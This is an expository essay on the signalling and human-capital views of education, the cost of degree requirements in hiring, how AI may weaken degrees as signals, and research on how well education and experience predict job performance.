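Someone who studies for four years and leaves without a degree has often failed courses, fallen ill or lost interest, and an employer may notice the effects of that without looking at the diploma. The last part of a degree may also make the earlier parts useful. In Bet On It's *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"*, Caplan gives the example of a car, which barely drives on three tyres, so the fourth adds far more than the third. He notes that most researchers nevertheless take sheepskin effects as evidence of signalling.

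In Hungary, graduates can be compared with people who completed the same courses but didn't get a degree. Students receive a certificate when they have passed all their courses, but to graduate they must also defend a thesis and pass a foreign-language exam, and the language exam stopped many of them. *Labour market success of non-completer higher education students and higher education degree-holders* (Csillag and Varga, 2025) followed about 22,000 people who got the certificate between 2011 and 2014. About 42% of them still had no degree three years later. They took 3.2 months longer than graduates to find full-time work, or 2.2 months longer after adjustment for subject, faculty and personal background, and they earned less at first.

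Part of this difference probably comes from the diploma itself, since both groups had passed the same courses. But their abilities were not identical. Csillag and Varga had no data on grades, and many of the people without diplomas had not shown that they could speak a foreign language, a useful skill in a small exporting country. Some employers may also have had to hire people with diplomas, because some professions require one.

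### Students who barely passed

Paco Martorell and Damon Clark found a cleaner comparison in Florida and Texas, where students had to pass an exam to get a high-school diploma. They used the same method as Mountjoy's study of Texas universities, with the pass mark as the cut-off. Students on either side of it had the same schooling, but those who passed were much more likely to get the diploma. Martorell and Clark focused on students taking the exam at the end of their final year, when failing was most likely to leave them without the diploma.

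Clark, writing for the University of Bristol, reported that earnings rose steadily with exam scores and jumped by only about $200 at the pass mark in each state. Passing raised the chance of getting a diploma by only about 50 percentage points, because some students who failed were exempt and some who passed missed other requirements, so the diploma's effect is roughly double the jump. Martorell and Clark combined the two states and estimated an effect within 1% of zero, as a share of average earnings. They ruled out anything above about 7%. When they used the conventional method, comparing people with and without diplomas and adjusting for characteristics such as sex and race, they found the 10 to 20% difference in earnings that earlier studies had reported. In this case, most of the diploma's apparent value came from differences between the people who had one and those who didn't.

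Clark suggested that employers could learn enough from interviews, references and the first weeks of work, and that so many applicants falsely claimed a diploma that the claim meant little. Neither point applies as easily to college degrees. Employers can check degrees more easily than diplomas, and Clark thought it unclear whether the result applied to college graduates. The study also followed students for only six years, when some were still in college and average earnings were below $10,000 a year. It is good evidence that a diploma doesn't automatically raise pay, but weaker evidence about a bachelor's degree, which many online forms require before the application is read.

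### How quickly employers find out

A degree matters most as a signal when an employer knows nothing else about a worker. As the employer sees more of the worker's output, pay should depend less on the degree and more on ability. Altonji and Pierret tested this in 2001 with a survey of young Americans who had taken an aptitude test whose results employers rarely saw. In the first years of work, pay was closely related to schooling and only weakly related to test scores. As workers gained experience, the scores predicted pay better and schooling predicted it less well. This is the pattern we would expect if employers first judge workers by their education and then learn about their ability from their work.

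Fabian Lange estimated in 2007 how quickly employers learn a worker's ability and found that their initial errors fell by half within three years. Few people would spend years in education just to acquire a misleading signal if its advantage faded that fast. Lange calculated that signalling could account for at most about a quarter of the gain from schooling. Deming's finding that the graduate premium more than doubles between ages 25 and 55 also counts against the idea that employers are merely fooled at the start.

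Arrow had anticipated this argument and thought it weaker than it looked. He wrote that an employer cannot isolate what one worker contributes to a complex production process. Employers may also learn how productive a worker is without raising the worker's pay to match. Bishop found that among people hired for the same or similar jobs, a worker who was 10% more productive started on at most 0.8% more pay. After a year the difference was about 2% in small non-union firms and zero in unionised workplaces with more than 100 employees. More productive workers were promoted more often, so some of their reward came through promotion.

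Employers also can't learn how able a worker is until one of them hires the worker. Stiglitz observed that educational sorting largely determines people's first jobs, and therefore what employers can later find out about them. Of two equally able people, the one with a degree may start as a junior analyst and the one without as a warehouse worker. Even if both employers learn quickly, the warehouse will learn how well its worker loads lorries, not how well that person could analyse data. A lasting pay gap between the two would not show that college had taught the analyst anything. The studies of employer learning are therefore better evidence that firms correct their opinion of people they have hired than of what happens to applicants they have screened out.

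A 2010 study by Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo suggests that college may reveal much of a graduate's ability to employers right away. They used the same American survey as Altonji and Pierret but looked at college and high-school graduates separately. College graduates' pay was linked to their test scores from the start of their careers, while for high-school graduates the link developed gradually. An employer who knows an applicant's college, subject and grades may have little left to learn about their ability. This supports the view that college gives employers information about ability, though it doesn't show that college teaches nothing.

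### How much of the return is signalling

The best-known high estimate comes from Caplan's *The Case Against Education* (2018), which puts signalling at about 80% of the financial return to education. He relies heavily on sheepskin effects and on how little of their learning students later remember or use at work. Caplan thinks a degree reveals intelligence, diligence and a willingness to conform. If he is right, people could gain collectively by studying less, and in an exchange on Econlib he argued that they would be better off spending fewer years in school and more at work.

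Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2021), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws and attributed a much lower share of the return to signalling. If employers don't realise that a new law has kept a worker in school longer, they take the extra schooling as a sign of ability and pay for that as well as for anything the worker learned. If they know about the law, they can allow for it, and pay rises only by what the schooling added to output. Aryal and colleagues used this difference by treating the change as known to employers in central municipalities and hidden from those elsewhere. They estimated that a year of schooling has a private return of 7.9%, with 70% of it from higher productivity and 30% from signalling. The gain to society is then about 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points using Caplan's share.

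The Norwegian estimate is more convincing than a calculation from sheepskin effects, because the law determined who stayed in school. But it depends on the assumption that employers in some places knew about the law and employers in others did not, which is hard to check. It also concerns extra schooling for teenagers, who may gain more from another year of basic education than college students do from their last year. By contrast, Bishop found that among 31,399 workers, those with more years of schooling were somewhat less productive than others in the same job with the same level of academic achievement. Bishop took this as strong support for signalling, but it could also arise because people hired with less schooling than usual tend to have some other strength that got them the job.

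One objection to this view is that if college were mostly an expensive test, someone would probably sell a cheaper one. American employers have legal reasons to be wary of tests, but applicants could pay to take one themselves. Caplan answers that an afternoon's test can measure intelligence but can't show that someone will keep doing dull work to a deadline for four years. That is plausible, and it makes his 80% estimate hard to check, because Arrow counted practice at working to deadlines as a real skill.

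The share explained by signalling probably varies by degree. Nursing and general arts courses teach such different things that an average is a poor guide to either. For entry-level jobs that accept a degree in any subject, signalling probably explains a larger share than the Norwegian average, because an employer that needed particular knowledge would name the subject.

### If AI makes coursework easier

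Spence's model depends on education costing less able workers more than it costs more able ones, and AI can change that difference. If workers earn 2 with the required education and 1 without it, and each unit of education costs a less able worker a₁ and a more able worker a₂, only the more able workers get the required education when its level lies between 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. The cases below keep these wages and use invented costs, so they are illustrations and not estimates of what AI has done.

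| Case | Cost to less able | Cost to more able | Levels that separate the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence's example | y | 0.5y | 1 to 2 |
| AI helps the less able | 0.6y | 0.5y | 1.67 to 2 |
| AI helps the less able until costs are equal | 0.5y | 0.5y | None |
| AI halves both costs | 0.5y | 0.25y | 2 to 4 |
| AI helps only the more able | y | 0.25y | 1 to 4 |

Suppose employers require an education level of 1.5, and AI then cuts the less able group's cost of reaching level y to 0.6y. The required education now costs a less able worker 0.9 and leaves 1.1 of the graduate wage of 2, which is more than the 1 available without it. Both groups therefore enrol, and employers that pay every graduate 2 lose money on the less able ones. To separate the groups again, employers must require a level of at least 1.67, which raises the more able group's minimum cost from 0.5 to 0.83. If the two groups'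 costs become equal, no requirement can separate them.

If AI halves the cost of education for everyone, the degree can still work as a signal, but only at a higher level. A requirement of 3 then separates the groups as 1.5 did before, and the more able get twice as much education at the same cost of 0.75. Real employers might ask for a master's degree where a bachelor's used to be enough. But they may not be able to adjust the requirement so precisely because, as Spence pointed out, education often comes in lumps. If the levels that separate the groups fall between a bachelor's and a master's degree, requiring either one will fail to separate them.

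In the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, 88% of undergraduates in the UK had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Many used it to explain ideas or summarise reading, but 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. Scarfe and colleagues, at the University of Reading, submitted answers to take-home psychology exams under the names of invented students. The answers were written by GPT-4, a 2023 model that writes much less well than current ones. Markers did not suspect 94% of them, and gave them marks that were on average about half a grade band above those of real students.

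On unsupervised work, AI seems to help less able students more, because a student who would have failed can now hand in the same essay as one who would have done well. This matters because, as Stiglitz explained, students sort themselves by ability only if they can fail. If nobody could fail, everyone would try for the best college and pass through it at the same rate. *On the Efficiency of a Competitive Equilibrium with Education as a Screening Device* (Thompson and Thompson, 1975) makes a related argument against Spence and Arrow, that further study can produce poor results that lower an employer's opinion of a student, and this risk discourages people from studying merely to impress. AI would remove that deterrent if it eliminated most poor results.

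Students can also use AI to learn. With a patient AI tutor, a struggling student may master material that would otherwise have been too hard. The degree would then be easier to earn because students had gained real skill. It would be a weaker signal of their initial ability, but graduates would be more productive. Employers that want knowledge would benefit, while those that use the degree to find fast learners would need another way to identify them.

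Colleges can use supervised exams and oral questioning to restore some of the difference in how hard a degree is for more and less able students to earn, though dissertations are harder to supervise. If they don't, the second of Arrow's two filters, passing the course, weakens. The first, admission, remains, since selective colleges still choose students partly on results from before they arrived. Employers would then have reason to care more about which college an applicant attended and less about whether the applicant finished. Graduates of colleges that admit nearly everyone would lose most, because exams were the main evidence of ability behind their degrees.

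## The view that degree requirements are an avoidable barrier

On both the human-capital and signalling views, employers have a good reason to ask for degrees. Critics think that in many jobs employers have no such reason, or that it is too weak to justify excluding everyone without a degree. Business researchers and campaigners mostly believe that employers are making a mistake and would correct it if they added up the costs. Since the 1970s, some sociologists have argued that the requirements keep good jobs for people from educated families. If they are right, giving employers better information would not end the requirements.

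### How a firm could make the mistake

Fuller and Raman are the best-known proponents of the view that employers are wrong to require degrees for these jobs. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, shares it, as does Opportunity@Work, an organisation that campaigns for "STARs", workers with a high-school diploma and no bachelor's degree who are "skilled through alternative routes". In Brookings' *States are leading the way in tearing the 'paper ceiling'* (2023), Opportunity@Work blames the false assumptions that low-paid workers have low skills and that only a bachelor's degree provides relevant ones. It adds that employers adopted degree screens piecemeal, mainly to cope with a surge of online applications. If so, many firms began requiring degrees without ever deciding that the job needed a graduate.

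An employer can end up with an unnecessary degree requirement by copying a competitor's job advertisement. Copying takes a few minutes, whereas writing an advertisement from scratch requires the recruiter to find out what the job involves. There is little direct evidence of copying, but there is some evidence of carelessness. Pam Belcher, who ran human resources at the hospital company LifePoint Health, told Fuller and Raman that all industries had "gotten lazy" about degrees. LifePoint had bought hospitals across the country and found that, for the same job, one would ask for a degree and another would not.

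Software then applies the requirement to every applicant. Fuller and Raman report that as many as 90% of large companies screen résumés automatically, and that this removes about half of all applications. A program can easily check for a degree, but judging whether someone who has run a shop could supervise an office takes more effort. Of the 600 business and human-resources leaders they surveyed, 61% agreed that their company rejected some people with the skills and experience for a middle-skill job because they had no degree.

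Recruiters have little reason to object to degree requirements. If they recommend a non-graduate who fails, the manager may ask why they took the risk, but if a graduate fails, they can reply that the person met the requirements. Nobody complains when the software rejects a good applicant, because nobody knows about that person. This is an inference about incentives, but it would explain why companies keep a filter they admit is faulty.

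The savings and costs of a degree requirement also fall on different budgets. In Fuller and Raman's data, advertisements for office supervisors offered an average of $65,200 when they required a degree and $51,100 when they didn't, although nine of the ten main skills were the same. Suppose a degree filter saves a recruiter from reading 100 applications at five minutes each. At $40 an hour, that saves about $330. If the filter also commits the firm to the higher salary, the supervisor's department pays an extra $14,100 a year. Fewer than half of the surveyed employers compared graduates with non-graduates on measures such as turnover and time to promotion, so most had no figures to show whether the extra salary was worth paying.

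The salary gap probably overstates the waste, though, because advertisements may list the same skills for very different jobs. One supervisor may manage forty people in Manhattan and another five in a small town.

### What employers said about the two groups

Fuller and Raman asked employers to pick a job that both recent graduates and non-graduates with relevant experience did in their company, and to compare the two groups.

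| Which group is more likely to show this? | Recent graduates | No difference | Experienced non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 31% | 49% | 19% |
| Reaching full productivity faster | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Faster promotion | 42% | 43% | 14% |
| Higher turnover | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Leaving for a competitor | 49% | 38% | 12% |

Over half of the employers paid the recent graduates more, usually by 11 to 30%. Fuller and Raman conclude that companies pay extra for people who are no more productive and leave sooner. But the employers who did see a difference in productivity rated the graduates as more productive by about three to two. These are also opinions, and most of the companies had not collected the data to check them.

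A bigger problem for entry-level jobs is that the survey did not compare recent graduates with beginners who have neither a degree nor relevant experience. If recent graduates already match people who have done similar work, an employer choosing between two beginners may have good reason to prefer the graduate. The survey is better evidence that experience can replace a degree than that a degree is irrelevant.

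Employers also gave reasons that fit the human-capital view. Of those with jobs that both groups did, 56% said the job had changed and needed new skills. Fuller and Raman accept this, but point out that the skills employers named, such as Excel or a database language, don't take four years to learn. They argue that many employers responded to a real need with a requirement that was much too broad.

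### Berg's personnel files

Ivar Berg, a sociologist then at Columbia's business school, questioned whether graduates were more productive long before this survey, in *Education and Jobs* (1970). According to Weyrich's *Failing Grades*, Berg's team interviewed managers and examined employee files at government agencies, banks, insurers and industrial firms. They found no dependable relationship between education and productivity among clerks, salesmen, technicians or junior executives. In some workplaces where graduates and non-graduates did the same job, the graduates were more often dissatisfied, left more often and had lower performance ratings.

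The most striking case was air-traffic control. When jet travel arrived in the late 1950s, the Federal Aviation Administration hired and trained 507 men, half of whom had no education beyond high school. Berg later counted the awards their supervisors had given them. About 30% of the high-school graduates had received none, compared with half of the college graduates. Of the high-school graduates, 43% had received at least two, compared with a little over a third of the college graduates.

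These figures show that men without degrees could do a very demanding job once their employer had trained them, but not that education makes no difference among applicants in general. The agency had selected all 507, so those without a degree may have had some other strength that got them in, as in Bishop's comparison. Awards are also a rough measure of how well someone directs aircraft. Weldon, in an early review headed *Education and Jobs*, noted that Berg admitted the data were sketchy and sometimes open to the opposite interpretation.

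Weyrich reports that Berg's book influenced Spence. But in Spence's main example, employers who pay more for graduates get more productive people, whereas if Berg is right, many employers pay more without any gain in productivity.

### Collins and the competition between status groups

In *Functional and Conflict Theories of Educational Stratification*, Randall Collins (1971) offered an explanation for why employers would do this. He started from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of the status group, whose members regard one another as equals because they share a way of speaking, dressing and behaving. Collins argued that schools mainly teach the culture of such groups, and that employers use education to fill senior posts with people who share the culture of those already in charge, and lower posts with people who respect it.

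*The Credential Society* (Collins, 1979) describes the degree as a kind of currency. A degree secures a good job only while few people have degrees, so when more people graduate, employers ask for more education and everyone has to study longer to reach the same position. Collins later compared the promise of advancement through education to wanting every school football team to win 90% of its games.

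Part of Collins's evidence was that employers' education requirements had risen over time. In 1937–38, 12% of employers in a national survey required managers to have a degree. In a 1967 survey of larger employers around San Francisco, 44% required at least a degree. For unskilled jobs, the share requiring at least a high-school diploma went from 1% to 17%. Some of the difference may come from comparing the whole country with one prosperous region. Collins also cited an estimate that only 15% of the century's rise in workers' education came from the growth of skilled occupations, with the rest occurring within occupations. Carnevale and colleagues agree that most of the rise occurred within occupations, but they attribute it to jobs becoming more demanding. Collins relied on Berg's analysis of official job descriptions from 1950 and 1960, which suggested that workers' education had risen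 faster than their jobs required.

Collins also used the San Francisco survey to test more directly whether 309 organisations set higher requirements when their technology was changing quickly, as the human-capital view would predict, or when they cared most about employees' values and loyalty. Collins measured the concern with values by the type of organisation and the importance employers gave to a clean police record and loyalty in past jobs. Technological change and concern with values both went with higher requirements for office staff and managers, but values and the organisation's prominence mattered more than technology. This is the best evidence for the theory in Collins's early work, but the survey could not separate a preference for people of the right class from a sensible wish for reliable staff. A bank that checks police records may simply want honest cashiers, who are better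 at the job.

Collins also found that educational requirements were highest in the organisations making the strongest efforts to integrate racially. He saw education as a substitute for open discrimination, which was becoming illegitimate. But large, nationally known firms may have required more education and tried harder to integrate for unrelated reasons.

More recent research counts against the simplest version of credential inflation, in which a degree loses value just because more people hold one. Lingnan University's *LU and Oxford study establishes new theory of "decredentialisation"* (2022) reports that graduates lose the economic return on their degree only when they lack adequate cognitive skills, which suggests that employers notice what graduates can do.

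The two kinds of critic want different remedies. Fuller and Raman ask chief executives to work out what degree requirements cost. Collins wanted to make formal credential requirements illegal. He also wanted to let secretaries train for their managers' jobs and hospital orderlies work their way up to become doctors. Stanley Goldfarb, a dean at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, told Weyrich that American medicine had tried apprenticeship without formal schooling a century earlier and that it "was a disaster". Collins's proposal is easier to defend for office work, where mistakes are rarely fatal.

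### Why haven't cheaper rivals won?

The most serious objection to both versions is the human-capital view's argument that rivals with lower costs should have undercut such firms. Suppose an insurer employs 500 claims clerks and pays each $6,000 a year more because it insists on graduates. A rival that hired equally good non-graduates would save $3 million a year, even if its managers didn't understand why. Firms that happened to hire sensibly would grow and the others would shrink, so after several decades such an expensive mistake should be rare.

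One reply is that firms get little feedback because, as Spence noted, they learn nothing about the people they exclude. Collins added that employers tend to "satisfice", looking for a better method only when results fall below an acceptable level. This explains why a firm that hires only graduates would not discover its error. It is less convincing for the many companies where graduates and non-graduates already do the same job, since their managers could compare them. It also doesn't explain why a rival that happened to hire non-graduates would fail to grow.

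Another reply is that firms imitate one another. Collins suggested that less prestigious firms copy the educational standards of prestigious ones, as they copy their wages. If every firm in an industry required a degree, none would have a cheaper rival to learn from. But in the occupations that Fuller and Raman studied, many employers advertised nearly identical jobs without asking for a degree. These cheaper rivals haven't displaced the firms that require degrees, so imitation is at best a partial explanation.

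The cost per firm may also be too small to matter. A company with a payroll of $60 million and ten office supervisors, each costing $14,100 more than necessary, wastes $141,000 a year. That is less than a quarter of 1% of payroll, and a good product or a cheap lease would easily outweigh it. This is the most convincing reply for jobs of which each firm has only a few, but it fails for the insurer with 500 clerks. It is also hard to reconcile with Fuller and Raman's claim that the first firm to drop the requirement could gain a competitive advantage. Their examples are encouraging but inconclusive. Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, estimated that it saved $7,000 to $23,000 on each patient registrar after it began hiring young people without degrees, and average retention rose from 18 months to three years. But Lifespan had also given these recruits six months of training, which may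 account for much of the improvement.

A firm that requires degrees may not have to pay extra where graduates are plentiful. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, asked Weyrich why an employer wouldn't take someone with more education if it could. If graduates accept the same wage as other applicants, a rival can't undercut the firm by hiring people without degrees. The excluded applicants then bear the loss, and competition doesn't correct this.

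Collins also argued that many of the employers with the highest requirements face little competition. Large American corporations had dominated their markets since the late nineteenth century and could afford the expense. Collins cited a study in which the most educated executives worked in the least vigorous companies, such as utilities and traditional financial firms. More recently, Cooper's *How State Governments Can Fight Degree Inflation* found that 63% of state and local government workers had a degree, against 39% in the private sector. Teachers account for some of that gap, but supervisors of office staff were also 14 percentage points more likely to have a degree if they worked for state or local government.

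Cooper's comparison suggests that competition restrains degree requirements, so it supports both Collins's reply and part of the objection. But competition can't remove a requirement written into law. Home interior designers, for example, need a bachelor's degree to work in eight states and no particular education in 24 others. The objection therefore shows only that private firms in competitive industries are unlikely to waste large sums on graduates in their main jobs. It doesn't rule out smaller mistakes, unnecessary requirements in public employment and licensed occupations, or requirements that cost the firm nothing.

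### Two expectations about AI

Optimists expect AI to let people do skilled work without the long preparation it used to need. In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will open some jobs by lowering technical barriers. The economist David Autor shares this hope. For example, a clerk might use AI to write database queries that once required a trained analyst. If the optimists are right, we should see employers drop degree requirements for such jobs, hire more non-graduates and find that they perform about as well as graduates.

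Sigelman and colleagues are only partly optimistic, because they also expect AI to make other jobs harder to enter by taking over junior tasks. The On EdTech article *Many explanations are making premature analysis on recent grad unemployment* objects that such forecasts rely on maps of which tasks are vulnerable to AI, and calls much of that work premature.

The optimists' own account of hiring also raises a problem for their forecast. If employers already reject people who could do the job, using AI to make more people able to do it won't get them past the degree requirement. AI would help only if it also led employers to reconsider their requirements, perhaps because the work had changed so much that they had to rewrite the job advertisement.

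Pessimists expect employers to rewrite job requirements badly. Colorado's government asked its managers to describe jobs by skills instead of degrees, but a specialist quoted by Cooper said they began listing job titles, which created another barrier. Experience requirements were common even before current AI systems. Inside Higher Ed (2019) cites a survey in which 61% of full-time entry-level jobs asked for at least three years' experience. AI could add to these requirements. THE Journal (2026) describes a report in which employers expect new graduates to arrive with skills they used to develop at work. Fuller and Raman recommend relevant experience and specific certificates as alternatives to a degree, which carries the same risk because a school-leaver may have neither.

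Harris (2025), in *Credentialism at Work*, argues that alternative credentials also burden workers, who spend their own money and time on training while employers avoid responsibility for it. Collins similarly predicted in 1979 that a loss of confidence in degrees would produce new types of credential rather than reduce their number. On this view, the share of job advertisements requiring a degree could fall sharply, but employers could demand experience, certificates or practice with AI tools instead and keep hiring much the same people.

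In a preface to the 2019 edition of *The Credential Society*, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, Collins expected AI to eliminate most paid work within 20 or 30 years. Collins thought that longer and longer education would soften the effects by keeping people out of the labour force, as a "hidden welfare state". Degree requirements would then keep rising even if hardly any jobs still needed a graduate.

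## Whether degrees and experience predict performance in the same job

An employer that requires a degree can turn away many people who would do the job well, even if graduates do it better on average. For example, if 1,000 people apply for a clerical job and 400 of them have degrees, the requirement excludes the other 600, however well each would do the job.

| Group | Applicants | Could do the job well | Share suitable |
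|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Others | 600 | 270 | 45% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 510 | 51% |

If the employer requires a degree, 60% of the remaining applicants are suitable, up from 51%. But the employer also rejects 270 of the 510 suitable applicants, which is more than half.

Whether a degree requirement helps an employer depends on how many people it needs. A firm that fills ten posts at random gets about five good clerks without the requirement and six with it. Losing the 270 suitable applicants without degrees does the firm no harm, because it still has 240 suitable graduates. But a small-town hospital with ten posts and only 20 applicants, at the same percentages, would have eight applicants with degrees, about five of them suitable. If it required a degree, it would leave at least two posts empty, although about ten of the 20 applicants could have done the job.

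The firm with 1,000 applicants could instead drop the degree requirement and give everyone a work-sample test, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, here processing a few sample claims. If two-thirds of the suitable applicants and one-third of the unsuitable ones pass, the firm is left with 503 people, 68% of them suitable. That is a higher share than under the degree requirement, and the firm loses 170 suitable people instead of 270.

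But at $30 a person, testing everyone costs $30,000, while checking for a degree costs almost nothing. A firm with ten posts could instead test 40 applicants chosen at random, for $1,200, and expect about 20 to pass, 14 of them suitable. If it tested 40 graduates, about 75% of those who passed would be suitable, rather than 70%. A firm with far more applicants than it needs can therefore gain a little from a degree requirement even if it has a good test.

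### What a correlation of .10 means

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its predictive validity, the correlation between what an employer measures at hiring and how well the person later performs. A correlation of 0 means the measure does not help predict performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 such measures, using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Years of education had a validity of .10, and only age and handwriting analysis had lower validity.

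*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains a 2022 reanalysis that lowered most of these figures. The last column of the table uses each correlation to estimate how many of 100 people who score above average on the measure would also perform above average in the job, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A useless measure would give 50. The column uses the revised correlations, except for education, which has no revised figure.

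| What the employer measures | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Above-average performers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with set questions and scoring | .51 | .42 | 64 |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63 |
| Work-sample test | .54 | .33 | 61 |
| Mental-ability test | .51 | .31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 52 |
| Years of education | .10 | No estimate | 53 |

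These are averages, and the validity of some predictors varies widely between workplaces. For interviews with set questions, the middle 80% of validities range from .18 to .66, so a badly designed one may predict performance little better than an ordinary chat.

The invented example slightly overstates how well a degree predicts suitability. Its correlation between having a degree and being suitable is about .15. With a correlation of .10, about 57% of graduates and 47% of the others would be suitable, so a degree requirement would raise the share who are suitable from 51% to 57%.

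However, the .10 covers years of education among people who applied for the same job, so it doesn't directly estimate what a bachelor's degree is worth. In Schmidt and Hunter's example, applicants for a semi-skilled manual job have between 9 and 12 years of schooling, and those with 12 would perform only slightly better than those with 9 or 10. The figure is also old, from a 1984 paper.

In 2009, Ng and Feldman pooled nearly 300 studies. *Does education level matter?* (2009), a post on a personnel-testing blog, lists their main results. Education correlated .09 with supervisors' ratings, almost the same as in the older research, but .24 with objective measures of performance. More educated workers were also more creative (.25) and less often absent (−.22). Ng and Feldman concluded that education has "quite robust validity" as a screening device and that it often justifies the higher cost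 of hiring educated people. The blogger concluded from the same numbers that there is still no good evidence that education predicts performance.

They disagree partly about which measure to trust. Supervisors may overlook differences in output, in which case .09 is too low. But objective measures exist mainly for jobs with countable output, such as sales, so the .24 may not apply to an office supervisor.

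Studies also disagree about whether people with more education learn more in job training. Schmidt and Hunter give a correlation of .20 between years of education and the amount learned, whereas Ng and Feldman found −.03. This disagreement matters for the argument that graduates cost less to train.

### What a small advantage is worth

Even a weak predictor can be worth using if good workers produce much more than poor ones. Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the value of a hiring method compared with choosing at random:

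gain per hire per year = r × SD × Z

Here r is the validity of the method, SD is the standard deviation of the dollar value of workers' output, and Z is the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the applicant average. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that SD is at least 40% of salary, or $16,000 in a job that pays $40,000.

The same formula can compare graduates with non-graduates. If 40% of applicants have a degree, the two groups are about 2.04 standard deviations apart on this yes-or-no measure. With a validity of .10, a graduate would produce about $3,300 a year more than a non-graduate (.10 × $16,000 × 2.04), or about 8% of salary. On these figures, the usual premium of 11 to 30% in Fuller and Raman's survey would be $4,400 to $12,000, which is more than the graduate's extra output is worth.

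With Ng and Feldman's .24 for objective measures, the advantage would be about $7,800, enough to cover the extra pay at many firms. Schmidt and Hunter also thought the true SD was usually well above 40% of salary. So the evidence doesn't settle whether employers overpay for graduates, but it suggests that a degree requirement is easiest to justify where graduates accept the same wage as everyone else.

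### The people who never got the job

Researchers can measure performance only among people whom an employer hired, and this can badly distort comparisons between graduates and non-graduates. Suppose the firm in the opening example hired graduates without a test but hired other applicants only if they passed the work sample. About 62% of the non-graduates it hired would be suitable, compared with 60% of the graduates. A researcher using its personnel files would conclude that degrees did not predict performance, although the share of applicants who were suitable was 15 points higher among graduates. Berg's figures on air-traffic controllers and Bishop's comparison of workers in the same job have this weakness.

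A related problem is range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its staff have similar scores, and the differences that remain predict little. The test may still have been very useful for choosing among applicants. Researchers try to correct for this with a formula:

corrected validity = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

In this formula, r is the correlation among employees, and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If the standard deviation is 15 among applicants and 10 among employees, U is 1.5, and an observed correlation of .25 becomes .36.

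Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but argue that researchers misused it for decades. Researchers took U from studies that tested applicants and then followed those who were hired. They applied it to all studies, although in about 80% of them the people tested already worked for the firm. Firms had rarely used the test in question to hire those workers, so the range of their scores had not narrowed much and needed little correction. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction where they saw no sound basis for it, which is the main reason the estimated validity of mental-ability tests fell from .51 to .31. Critics reply that range restriction can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the firm originally hired a small fraction of applicants using a measure very similar to the test, which they think is rare.

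No formula fully solves the problem for degrees. A firm that requires them has few non-graduates to study, and a firm that doesn't may have hired unusually good ones. Applicants also sort themselves before the firm sees them. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between education and mental ability at about .55 in the general population, but they expect it to be small among people who apply for the same job. If a firm dropped its requirement, a wider range of people might apply, and a degree could then predict performance better than it does now. The .10 correlation may therefore understate what some employers would lose by dropping the requirement.

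### Whether experience does better

Critics of degree requirements often suggest that employers ask for experience instead, and more employers now do so, even for entry-level jobs. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 samples of workers. Experience gained before joining the firm had a correlation of .06 with performance, and even experience in a relevant job or occupation had a correlation of only .07. Prior experience had a correlation of .11 with results in training and none with whether people left, so asking for it probably doesn't reduce turnover.

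Managers see new staff improve, which seems to conflict with this. Schmidt and Hunter describe research in which performance rose steadily over about the first five years in a job and then levelled off. Among workers with up to five years in the job, experience correlated .33 with supervisors' ratings and .47 with scores on a work-sample test. But those workers had learned the job with their current employer. Some of what people learn with one employer is of no use to the next, and years of service don't show how well someone did the work.

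The evidence against requiring some experience is weaker than the evidence against requiring a lot. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that earlier experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, though few studies had looked at this. An employer that needs a clerk to be useful in the first week may have good reason to prefer someone who has done the work before. In *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge advised employers to keep considering experience but find better ways to measure it. Simple measures, such as the number of years in a similar job, predicted performance poorly.

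### Tests for people who haven't learned the job

The measures that predict performance best are mostly specific to the job, which limits their use for beginners. Sackett and colleagues say that work samples and job-knowledge tests don't suit entry-level jobs in which people acquire the skills after they start. Someone who has never kept accounts can't prepare a balance sheet or pass a test of accounting knowledge, though a firm can ask anyone to sort sample insurance claims after a short explanation. Employers can interview beginners with set questions that don't assume knowledge of the job, but Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell whether these interviews work as well as those for experienced applicants. Interviews like these are also hard to hold with thousands of people, though AI can now run some of them.

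Employers can hire beginners on trial for six to eight months and keep the good ones. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of these trials at .44. But trials are expensive, and the two researchers had found that supervisors put off dismissing weak recruits and gradually lowered their standards.

Mental-ability tests are cheap and don't require applicants to know the job. They now seem to predict performance less well than they once did. A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at .23, perhaps because performance now depends more on teamwork. The tests remain the best predictor of how much people learn in long training programmes. But replacing a degree requirement with such a test might not open the job to more people, because black applicants in the United States score on average about 0.8 of a standard deviation below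 white applicants.

Employers can do without the mental ability test, though. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six measures together had a validity of .61, and that leaving out mental ability reduced it only to .56. Several of the other five, such as integrity tests and questions about an applicant's past, can work for beginners.

An employer that already uses a good test learns little more from applicants' education. Schmidt and Hunter calculated that adding years of education to a mental-ability test raised its validity from .51 to .52, and they thought even that gain was probably an overestimate. A degree requirement is most useful to an employer that isn't willing to test or interview applicants properly.

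### What managers think they see

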